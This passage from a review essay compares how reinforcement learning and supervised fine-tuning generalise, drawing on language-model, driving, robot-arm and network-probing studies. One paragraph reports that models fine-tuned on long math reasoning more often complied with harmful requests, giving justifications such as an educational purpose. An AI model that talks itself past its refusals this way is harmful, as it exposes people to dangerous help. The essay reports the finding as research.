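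Varied instructions almost completely fixed the failure on renamed moves. In the card game, they raised success from about a quarter to 70% when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, but hardly helped when the values were 11 to 13. The model could then follow a new rule, but it could not calculate with numbers missing from its training; written reasoning gave it that ability. The collapse in Chu and colleagues' navigation task was therefore probably a failure to follow instructions, while in their card game SFT on answers without reasoning had also left a gap in ability.

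The comparison with RL in this experiment is less reliable. RL on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 43% on familiar Sokoban puzzles, against 99% for SFT on reasoning, so something had gone wrong with the RL training itself, regardless of how well it generalised. Lin and colleagues also reported results from the saved version of each model with the best average score, and that average included the unfamiliar tests. The written reasoning used for SFT came from a model they had already trained on these tasks by RL, and they kept only its correct solutions.

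### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a broader kind of novelty than renamed moves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they tested whether training on mathematics alone helps with other subjects. They compared more than 20 publicly available models and found that those trained by RL usually transferred their gains to other tasks better than those trained by SFT. But the models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment.

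They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems. The SFT copy learned from correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The RL copy wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. Some of the scores were:

| Test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
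| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transferred well to planning, where it was slightly ahead of RL. Its worst results came from losing abilities the model already had. On instruction following, the RL copy barely improved, while the SFT copy lost over a third of its score.

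Huan and colleagues found that RL had also changed the model's choice of words less than SFT had. When they asked for a resignation email, the RL copy's answer contained 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, and the SFT copy's contained 158. Many of these were expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a long mathematical argument but not a resignation email.

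The RL copy had less reason to change, because it learned from its own solutions, while the SFT copy had to adopt another model's style. The experiment used the same problems for each copy but changed both the training signal and the source of the solutions, so it can't show which difference preserved the model's abilities. The amount of data also differed, since RL produces several solutions to each problem.

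### Matching the data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference in data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems, then gave it twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, including science, planning and physical common sense. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

SFT on one correct solution per problem did much worse. Training on solutions by Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, raised the average only to 34.9. Hou and colleagues then had the RL-trained copy write the solutions and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model, which scored 38.7. Training on the best mixture, with 70% of solutions from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B, gave a score of 40.1.

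Much of the remaining gap may again have to do with following instructions. The model that had learned from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options and guessing would give about 10%, and 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. A model is unlikely to score that far below chance unless many of its answers are in a form the scoring program can't read. These two tests account for about 70% of the difference between that model and the RL-trained one. On the other ten tests, it averaged 41.7 and the RL-trained model averaged 44.7.

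Next, Hou and colleagues increased the amount of SFT data. RL had generated eight rollouts for each problem, some right and some wrong, so there were several ways to match the quantity:

| What the SFT data matched in RL training | SFT examples |
|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | about 10,000 |
| Correct rollouts for each problem | 39,623 |
| All rollouts for each problem | 138,264 |

SFT came close to RL when it used the same number of correct rollouts. When it used the same total number of rollouts, correct or not, generated by the RL-trained copy of the model, it scored 43.7, against 43.8 for RL. About 71% of these examples ended in a wrong answer, so the model was mostly imitating failed attempts, which Hou and colleagues suggest still contain useful steps. Repeating a smaller set of examples until the computation was about equal worked less well, so the number of different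 solutions mattered.

SFT finally overtook RL, scoring 44.4, with a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, a half-and-half mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results are closer to ties than to wins for SFT, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues trained only one model under each condition.

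These results are still strong evidence that imitation can generalise. A model trained only by imitation did as well on unfamiliar tests as the RL model. But the quantity of data alone was not enough, since SFT scored only 36.7 when Qwen3-14B wrote all 138,264 examples. The data that worked came mostly from a model that RL had already improved, so the experiment shows that imitation can pass on what RL has found, but not that imitation could have found it.

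To explain why more data helped, Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods used in the solutions, such as proof by contradiction or modular arithmetic. They counted 138 methods, many of them rare, and the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on data with fewer rare methods used such methods successfully in 40 answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on the fuller data.

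They also proved a version of this for a very simple network. Each training question contains clues to *K* correct answers, but the SFT examples nearly always give the same answer. Each new question contains only one clue. RL learns to use every clue. SFT learns a clue if its answer makes up at least 1/log *K* of the examples for that question, but gets at most half of the new questions right if that share is 1/*K* or less. For *K* = 1,000, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. The proof favours RL because it uses the exact average reward over all answers. In practice, RL must sample an answer before it can reward it, and Wang and colleagues' earlier work on route planning showed that it may then converge on that answer at the expense of the others.

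### Difficult examples, long training and stronger models

RL also differs from SFT in which problems it learns from. Most of these studies used an RL algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers a problem eight times, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns almost nothing from problems that are currently too easy or too hard for it,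 whereas with SFT it learns from all of them.

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering explains RL's advantage in models that handle images. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B classify each training photograph eight times and sorted the photographs by how often the model was right. They then used SFT to train separate copies on the easy, medium and hard photographs, with equal numbers of each, and tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on artistic pictures of the same objects, such as paintings.

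Hard examples raised accuracy on photographs by 7.1 percentage points but lowered it on artistic pictures by 14.1. Medium examples raised both, by 7.3 and 1.4 points. Adding just 5% of hard examples to a mixture of easy and medium ones lowered accuracy on artistic pictures by 3.7 points. The hard examples also caused larger changes to the network's weights during training, which may be why a few of them reduced accuracy so much.

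Ordinary SFT averaged 57.6% over four unfamiliar tests, some of which involved finding a described object in an image. RL averaged 59.5%, and SFT without the hard examples averaged 62.1%. The three methods ranked in the same order with a smaller model. However, when Lu and colleagues trained all of the smaller model's weights instead of a small added set, RL scored higher on artistic pictures, with 50.6% compared with 45.0% for SFT using medium examples.

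Like RL, the filter requires the model to attempt each example several times and have its answers checked, here to identify the examples that are too hard. SFT then benefits from the model's own trials without training on them.

In an experiment on reasoning about images, Lu and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on only its own correct answers. It averaged 53.2%, compared with 53.1% for RL, and the smaller model averaged 47.6%, compared with 48.1%. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to removing RL altogether, because the solutions came from a model that had not been through RL in the experiment. But somebody still had to check which answers were right, and that check gives the same information as a reward. SFT on solutions from a stronger model did slightly better than either method, and leaving out problems that were too easy or too hard improved it further.

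The length of training can also determine how imitation compares with reinforcement learning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores rose while some other scores stagnated or fell, much as Huan and colleagues had found. Over eight passes, though, most of the falling scores recovered to above their starting values. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

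The model's answers became very long early in training, then shortened as its scores recovered. Ren and colleagues think that it first copied the form of long reasoning and only later learned to use it. Repeating examples helped it learn this. With the same number of updates, a model that saw about 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on the science test, while one that saw 20,000 examples once scored 46.8%. But doubling the number of passes and keeping the updates large until the end eventually damaged the model.

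The quality of the examples also mattered. SFT on short human solutions to the same mathematics problems, some with missing steps, lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Correct reasoning can also be a poor example if it changes direction too often. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that removing the solutions that branched off most often helped SFT generalise better.

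These results depended on the strength of the original model. With the same data and training, the 14-billion-weight model improved on a wide range of tests, while a 1.7-billion-weight model gained little or got worse on every test. The smaller model kept producing long answers without the improvement that the larger model eventually showed.

Ren and colleagues also briefly compared SFT with GRPO, using the same original model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. RL also contributed indirectly to SFT in their experiments, because one of the models that supplied solutions, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason through RL.

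### New abilities or more reliable ones

If imitation can match RL when it has the right solutions to copy, RL's special contribution would have to be finding solutions that nobody has supplied. Researchers dispute whether RL does this in language models. Much of the argument concerns pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. After RL, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

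| Attempts (*k*) | Original model, pass@*k* | After RL, pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

The RL model is far better when it gets one attempt at each problem, and most users would prefer it. But given 50 attempts, the original model solves problems that the RL model never will. RL has made the model more reliable on some problems without giving it a new ability, and has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

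Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the original models overtook them when *k* was large. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, introduced new patterns of reasoning. On this evidence, RL made the models more reliable at what they could already do, while imitation extended what they could do, which is nearly the opposite of the popular claim that RL generalises better.

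One objection is that a model can succeed by luck when *k* is large. If a problem has 1,000 possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. In their review of the dispute, Hou and colleagues describe work by Wen and others, who counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, RL could extend a model's reasoning ability.

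Other replies concern how the RL was done. Hou and colleagues report that Mingjie Liu and others found that, after prolonged RL, a model could use strategies the original model could not reach. Yiyou Sun and others found that RL-trained models could combine skills they had already learned but remained weak on problems that needed a wholly different approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training problems follow a planned sequence, called a curriculum.

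A curriculum addresses a weakness of GRPO, which is that a model gets no signal from a problem it fails on all eight attempts. If the model first learns an easier problem that shares some of the steps, it may begin to succeed occasionally on the harder one, and RL can then build on those successes. So the pattern that Yue and colleagues found may reflect the problems and the length of training rather than a fixed limit of RL. On the other hand, Hou and colleagues note several reports that reasoning scores can improve under suitable conditions even when the rewards are random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement in those cases must have come from abilities the model already had.

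A model that gets better at judging its own answers can also appear to have gained a new ability. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a model's work into producing a candidate answer and deciding whether to keep it or try again. Suppose each candidate has a 40% chance of being right and the model always keeps a right one. If it never detects its mistakes, its final accuracy is 40%. If it detects half of them and tries again each time, accuracy rises to 57%, and if it detects 90%, to 87%, even though the candidates are no better than before.

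In arithmetic tests, Zhao and colleagues found that RL's better generalisation came mainly from decisions about whether to keep or revise a candidate answer. They attribute this to how each method distributes the training signal. RL applies the reward for a complete attempt equally to the candidate answer and the decision that follows it. SFT trains the model to match every token, so if a candidate takes 300 tokens and the decision takes one, nearly all the training signal comes from the candidate. An SFT model can therefore learn to write "Let me recheck" without learning when to revise its answer. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such models corrected a wrong answer only 3–5% of the time, regardless of how many examples of successful correction their training data contained.

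This may also be why extra attempts during training helped so much in Chu and colleagues' card game. But recognising mistakes is not enough if the model never produces a right answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the main obstacle on unfamiliar arithmetic problems was the quality of the candidate answers.

### Transfer between tasks and knowledge of causes

The tests in these studies measure whether training on one task improves performance on another, not whether a model knows what causes what. Calling a left turn "left" instead of "west" doesn't change the streets, and the arithmetic is the same whether a king is worth 10 or 13. Even the harder Sokoban puzzles kept the same rules for pushing boxes. None of the researchers made an unannounced change to how one part of the task affected another, or removed a misleading clue as de Haan and colleagues did with the brake light.

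The RL models also had little opportunity to learn from the consequences of their actions. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the model moved to the next scene only after a correct action. After a wrong one, it received a message saying so but never saw where the action would have led. In Lin and colleagues' version of Sokoban, RL rewarded moves that matched the expert's. In the mathematics experiments, the reward depended on the final answer. These models mostly received feedback on whether their answers were correct, so the theoretical argument that RL lets a model run experiments hardly applies to them.

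Transfer can also occur when the training examples contain nothing about the new subject. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on Countdown, a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target, using only SFT on examples with long reasoning. The model's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8%. It seems to have learned to try an approach, check the result and go back if necessary. These habits are useful in many new situations, but they aren't a model of any particular world.

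What models learn from supervised fine-tuning can also transfer in unwanted ways. After fine-tuning on long mathematical reasoning, Ren and colleagues' models complied more often with harmful requests. Two-thirds of their answers to such requests contained a justification for going ahead, such as an educational purpose, compared with 6% for the original model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their own reasons for refusing as another obstacle.

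In 2025, Brian Lu and others addressed the causal question more directly by testing models on causal reasoning. Hou and colleagues report that Lu's group found RL's advantage depended on model size and task difficulty. But a model may reason correctly about causes described in a question and still not know how its own surroundings respond to its actions. To test that in Sokoban, a researcher could make the boxes slide until they hit a wall, let the model try a few pushes, and then ask it to predict the board after the next one. Researchers can also look inside the networks, as Shi and others did when they compared the internal features of models trained by RL and by imitation. The *ECHO* experiments showed that better task scores can't replace such tests.

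## Robots and vehicles trained by reward and by imitation

Robots are a stronger test of the claim about RL than language models are, because a robot has to deal with the results of its own actions. When the language models made a mistake, they usually got an error message or lost the reward. A robot arm that knocks a cup over has to carry on with the cup on its side. Demonstrators seldom make a mistake and then correct it, and researchers often discard failed demonstrations, so a robot trained by imitation is badly prepared to recover, and one error leads to others.

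In robots, RL has its largest advantage over imitation when something goes wrong during a task. This could be because RL taught the robots how their actions change the world, or only because it gave them practice in recovering from mistakes.

### Driving in difficult traffic

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving car company Waymo used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, to train driving policies in a simulator. The policy drove one car, and all other traffic repeated its recorded movements. Their method combined imitation of the human driver with a simple reward, which was zero in normal driving and negative when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

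They compared this with behaviour cloning, RL alone, and an imitator that practised in the simulator. This last policy learned to make its own driving resemble the human's, but received no penalty for collisions. A separate network estimated how likely each segment was to end in a crash or near miss, and all four policies trained on the most dangerous 10%. The table gives the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road:

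| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination of imitation and RL failed 38% less often than the better imitator. Over all segments, the practising imitator did slightly better than the combination, though the difference is within the variation between training runs, and RL alone did worst. The practising imitator, which had no reward for safety, achieved about half of the combination's improvement over cloning.

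The collision penalty may explain much of the rest. Lu and colleagues suggest that an imitator is insensitive to small collisions because a drive that clips a parked car still looks much like a human drive. But the combined policy also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to crash.

They argue that RL can establish causal relationships between observations, actions and outcomes because the policy acts during training. However, they measured the policy's failures without testing whether it had learned these relationships, and their simulator misrepresented the consequences of some actions. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle, replaying its recorded path, hit the policy's car because that car was no longer where the human driver had been.

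Learned traffic models, which can react to the car, are a possible replacement for recordings. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested one by making the main car follow its recorded path while the model controlled everyone else. In one scene, the car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind ran into it. In about a quarter of the scenes, the traffic became clearly less realistic when the model no longer controlled the main car. An RL agent trained with such a model could correctly learn that stopping at junctions causes collisions in simulation, and then drive dangerously on a real road.

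### Robot arms with new objects and new positions

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison for robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Liu and colleagues used OpenVLA, an open-source model built on a language model with 7 billion weights, to control a simulated arm that had to put an object on a plate.

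The SFT model trained on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates an efficient path to the object. More demonstrations, up to 64,000, didn't help. The RL model started with 140 demonstrations and then practised, receiving a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The RL algorithm, PPO, uses a learned estimate of future reward to judge actions.

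Both models trained with 16 objects, 16 tables and varied positions. These are some of their success rates, averaged over three runs, with the share of its familiar score that each model kept:

| Test | SFT | RL | Kept by SFT | Kept by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong patterns over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
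| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects outside the usual area | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

The RL model did better with new visuals only because it was already better without them. It had a real advantage with unseen objects and new wording, and a much larger one when the arm or the object was in an unexpected place.

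Better recognition explains only part of the RL model's advantage on unseen objects. The SFT model grasped the right object in 82% of attempts and the RL model in 88%, a gap of 6 percentage points, compared with 26 points for completed tasks. The SFT model often failed after it had found the object. In one example, it kept trying to grasp something it was already holding.

Liu and colleagues also found that the RL model learned to retry after a failed grasp and to follow an object that had moved. The SFT model continued without adjusting, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such cases. During training, the RL model's arm also moved through a wider area and a greater range of angles. The comparison therefore varied both the reward and the data, and it did not include an imitation model trained on corrections to its own attempts, as in DAgger.

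*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which RL generalises better than imitation, as Liu and colleagues found, but takes far more resources to train.

### Results on real robots

Practice on a real robot is slow and wears out the machine, so researchers more often train in simulation and then test on the real robot. *RL Token* (2026) notes that real-world practice can still lead to faster or more reliable strategies that nobody demonstrated.

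The closest real-world follow-up to Liu and colleagues is by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*. They gave a real arm four tasks: picking up and placing an object, pushing a cube, and opening and closing a drawer. Some models learned only from 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task. Others also learned from 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. A third group started from this mixture and then practised by RL in the simulator, while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations. Average success on the real robot was:

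| Model | Real demonstrations | Real and simulated demonstrations | With RL added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

Performance also dropped least with RL when Shi and colleagues changed the objects or the arm's starting pose, though they tested this on only one task. More varied images did not explain the benefit. On the pick-and-place task, π0.5 reached 67.2% with artificially altered videos of the real demonstrations and 81.3% with RL.

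The gains also depended on imitation. A π0.5 model trained only in simulation succeeded 6.3% of the time on the real arm, and RL that started without simulated demonstrations had barely improved after three million steps. The real-world figures come from one trained model per condition, so another training run might give different results.

*VLaRL* (2026) reports a weaker result. It left a VLA model unchanged and used RL in simulation to train a small network that corrects the model's movements. On a real robot with unseen objects, successes rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 at pushing blocks and from 22 to 25 at stacking cups, but these differences could easily be due to chance. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that a policy refined by RL also worked in unfamiliar environments and on unfamiliar robots, but attributes this partly to earlier training on both simulated and real images.

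### Learning from a robot's own attempts

How well RL generalises may depend on the variety of the training tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 to pick up household objects in simulation, on between 1 and 144 tasks, each a combination of object and room. After RL on a single task, the model got worse at picking up other objects. RL on many tasks raised success by up to 58 percentage points in unseen rooms and up to 39 points with unseen objects.

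The kind of variety also mattered. Training with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while training with many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. A different room mostly changes what the robot sees, but a different object may need a different grip.

Korniak and colleagues also compared three methods that learned from the robot's own attempts. The first imitated only the attempts that succeeded. The other two used every attempt to train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from an action. One of them left the policy unchanged and used the critic to choose the best of 32 proposed movements, while the other trained the policy to produce movements that the critic rated highly.

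The methods with a critic generalised much better than imitating successful attempts. Each method collected later attempts with its own improved policy, so they trained on different data, but the result suggests that practice alone isn't enough to generalise this well. A successful attempt may contain a bad grasp followed by a recovery. An imitator learns to copy both, while a critic can learn that the bad grasp made success less likely.

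The critic's knowledge transferred mainly between similar objects. When the training set grew to include soap dispensers and salt shakers, the method that only chose between proposed movements improved from 24% to 44% on wine bottles, which it had never practised with. A critic learns about the effects of actions, but only their effects on the reward, so it need not predict where the bottle will end up.

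### Familiar movements in changed scenes

Imitators can also fail when no recovery is involved. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested VLA models after SFT on a standard set of tasks. The models performed well under changes that didn't alter the required movement, such as a rephrased instruction, but much worse when the new scene or instruction required a different one. In 381 tests of π0.5, 69% of attempts followed a movement familiar from training instead of the one required. Only 4% had no coherent movement.

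When the target moved 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. But when two objects swapped places, the arm often went to whichever object was now in the usual place, even if that object had also moved slightly. In training, each instruction nearly always went with the same movement, so the model could choose a movement from the instruction without working out what the scene required. The instruction played a similar role to the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example.

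More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem. On tests that required a different movement, π0.5 scored at least 34 points lower than on familiar tasks, whether it was trained on a quarter of the original data or all of it. Changing the kind of demonstration helped far more. Chen and colleagues trained a real arm on scenes where the same instruction required different movements, and paired those scenes during training. Success with objects in unseen positions rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. In these scenes, the arm could no longer match the demonstrations by choosing a movement from the instruction alone. RL in the original scenes might not have stopped it from choosing movements this way, because doing so would still have earned the reward there.

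*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a benchmark that controls how test situations differ from training. In many older benchmarks, the two barely differ. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful sequence of actions in MountainCar and replayed it from 100 new starting positions, ignoring where the car was. The replay averaged −104.87, better than the −110 needed to count as solving the task.

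In Labyrinth, an agent sees a whole maze from above and moves one square at a time. The walls, start and goal can each change separately. Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six imitation methods on shortest routes through 100 mazes of 5 by 5 squares, always from the bottom left to the top right:

| Test | Success across the six methods |
|---|---|
| Training mazes | 4–75% |
| Same walls, new start | 9–80% |
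| Same walls, new start and goal | 0% |
| New walls, usual start and goal | 0–5% |

The networks failed with new goals even though the walls were familiar. An agent that had learned what its moves do in those mazes could have planned a new route, so the failure suggests the networks had not learned this. But the goal never moved during training, so they may have learned to ignore it, just as the language models ignored instructions that never varied.

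Practice in recovering from errors did not help with new mazes. DAgger solved only 4% of them, even with an expert's corrections. It had practised only in the training mazes, and learning to recover from a wrong turn in one maze doesn't teach an agent to find its way through a different one.

Imitation can do better than these low scores, however. Behaviour cloning solved 2% of the new mazes at first, 34% after ten times as much training, and 53% with a larger network. Gavenski and Rodrigues think the larger network had learned to interpret the images better without learning to navigate. They didn't train an agent on the task's reward, so the benchmark can't show whether RL would have done better.

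### Recovery as a rival explanation

The ability to try again can make a robot look much better at generalising, even if it knows no more about the world. Suppose two robots are equally good at grasping. Each attempt succeeds 70% of the time with familiar objects and 40% with unfamiliar ones. One robot gives up after a failed grasp, and the other tries up to three times:

| | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects | Share of familiar score kept |
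|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 40% | 57% |
| Up to three attempts | 97% | 78% | 81% |

These invented figures are close to Liu and colleagues' results for unseen objects, where the SFT model kept 58% of its score and the RL model kept 76%. The second robot needs only a rule such as "if the gripper is empty, reach for the object again". To follow this rule, it has to represent the current state, but it doesn't have to predict what its next movement will do. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, OpenVLA received only the current image, so it had no record of its previous attempts.

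Researchers can also teach recovery separately. *FoRe* (2026) notes that successful demonstrations give little guidance on what to do after a failed grasp, and uses RL to refine a policy used only for retrying. *OGPO* (2026) combines SFT with offline RL to improve recovery without new practice.

Recovering from mistakes probably explains much of RL's advantage when the arm or the object is out of place. It is a less obvious explanation for RL's better results with reworded instructions, and Korniak and colleagues' comparison suggests that learning which actions lead to failure also matters. To measure how much recovery contributes, researchers could give the imitator demonstrations that begin just after a mistake, or end every test at the first failed grasp.

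They would also need to change how objects respond to the robot. Liu and colleagues changed what the arm saw, what it had to pick up and where things were, but they did not make any object heavier or more slippery. Shi and colleagues' simulator handles only rigid objects, so their robots could not practise with a towel or a half-empty bag. If a cup suddenly became slippery, a robot that had only learned to retry might drop it the same way each time. A robot with a causal model of gripping could infer from the first failure that it should squeeze harder.

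## What has been found inside trained networks

A robot's behaviour doesn't always show whether it predicts the results of its actions or only follows a rule, so researchers have begun to look inside the networks. They have found a plan inside a game-playing agent that learned from reward, and a working model of the game board inside a network that learned only to imitate. But a network can imitate almost perfectly even when its internal map of the world is badly wrong.

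### Reading a network and editing it

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from them. To build a probe for the position of a cup, a researcher records the network's activations in thousands of scenes, labels each scene with the cup's true position, and trains the probe to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights *w*ₖ for each possible answer *k*. For each answer, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total.

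A probe can accurately predict a fact that the network itself has not computed. The activations may contain little more than a copy of the input, and the probe may compute the fact from that copy. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, and measure how much less accurate it is.

The network may also encode a fact that it never uses. Suppose one layer of a robot's network outputs two numbers, one showing whether the cup is on the left and the other whether the lamp is on, and no later layer uses the second. A probe could read both facts perfectly, but changing the second number would never change what the robot does.

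Researchers therefore also edit the activations so that the probe's reading changes, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as it should. In Pearl's terms, the edit is an intervention, whereas a probe finds an association between activations and a fact. The edit shows what causes the network's output, which is a separate question from whether the network has a model of cause and effect in the world.

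Richens and colleagues note that probing may find a model in an agent whose planning errors prevent the method in their theorems from recovering it from behaviour, though probes usually look for a state representation.

### A plan inside an agent trained by reward

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes and edits to study an agent that plays Sokoban. Each level is an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets, and one bad push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent trained by model-free RL for 250 million steps. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and the agent updates it three times before each move.

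Earlier work had suggested that agents of this design plan. They beat MuZero, a well-known model-based agent, at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when they have extra time to think. But a large set of learned rules of thumb might have the same effects, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the agent would store two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so, from which direction it will next arrive;
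- whether a box will leave the square, and if so, in which direction the agent will next push it.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode.

A linear probe for one square needs only 160 weights, one for each combination of 32 activations and five answers. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. In all three layers, probes applied to the agent's memory predicted both facts far better than probes applied to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes a great deal but barely helped the memory probes. The agent therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the matching position in its memory.

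When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. During the first few moves of a level, and even between moves, these paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent began with an obvious route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. In others it reassigned boxes to different targets.

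These are selected examples, but a larger test gave consistent results. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. The probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those updates, as they should if the agent was still working on its plan.

To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its memory by adding a probe's weights for an answer to the activations *g* at a square:

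*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ.

They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
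|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked too, so disturbing the agent on the short route is sometimes enough to send it the long way. But edits using the probes' weights worked much more often, especially in the last layer. The agent also began to benefit from extra computation time at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans reliably.

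This is the best evidence so far that reward alone can lead a model-free agent to predict the results of its actions and use those predictions. The probes found the actions the agent plans to take and where the boxes will go as a result. This is less than a full world model, which would also cover the results of every other action. The agent must have some information about consequences to reject a route that won't work, but nobody has yet located that information in the network.

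Bush and colleagues also found that the agent formed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. These changes altered the layout but not the rules for pushing boxes. They found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. They didn't train an imitator on Sokoban, so the experiment can't show that the plan depends on reward.

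### A board inside a network trained by imitation
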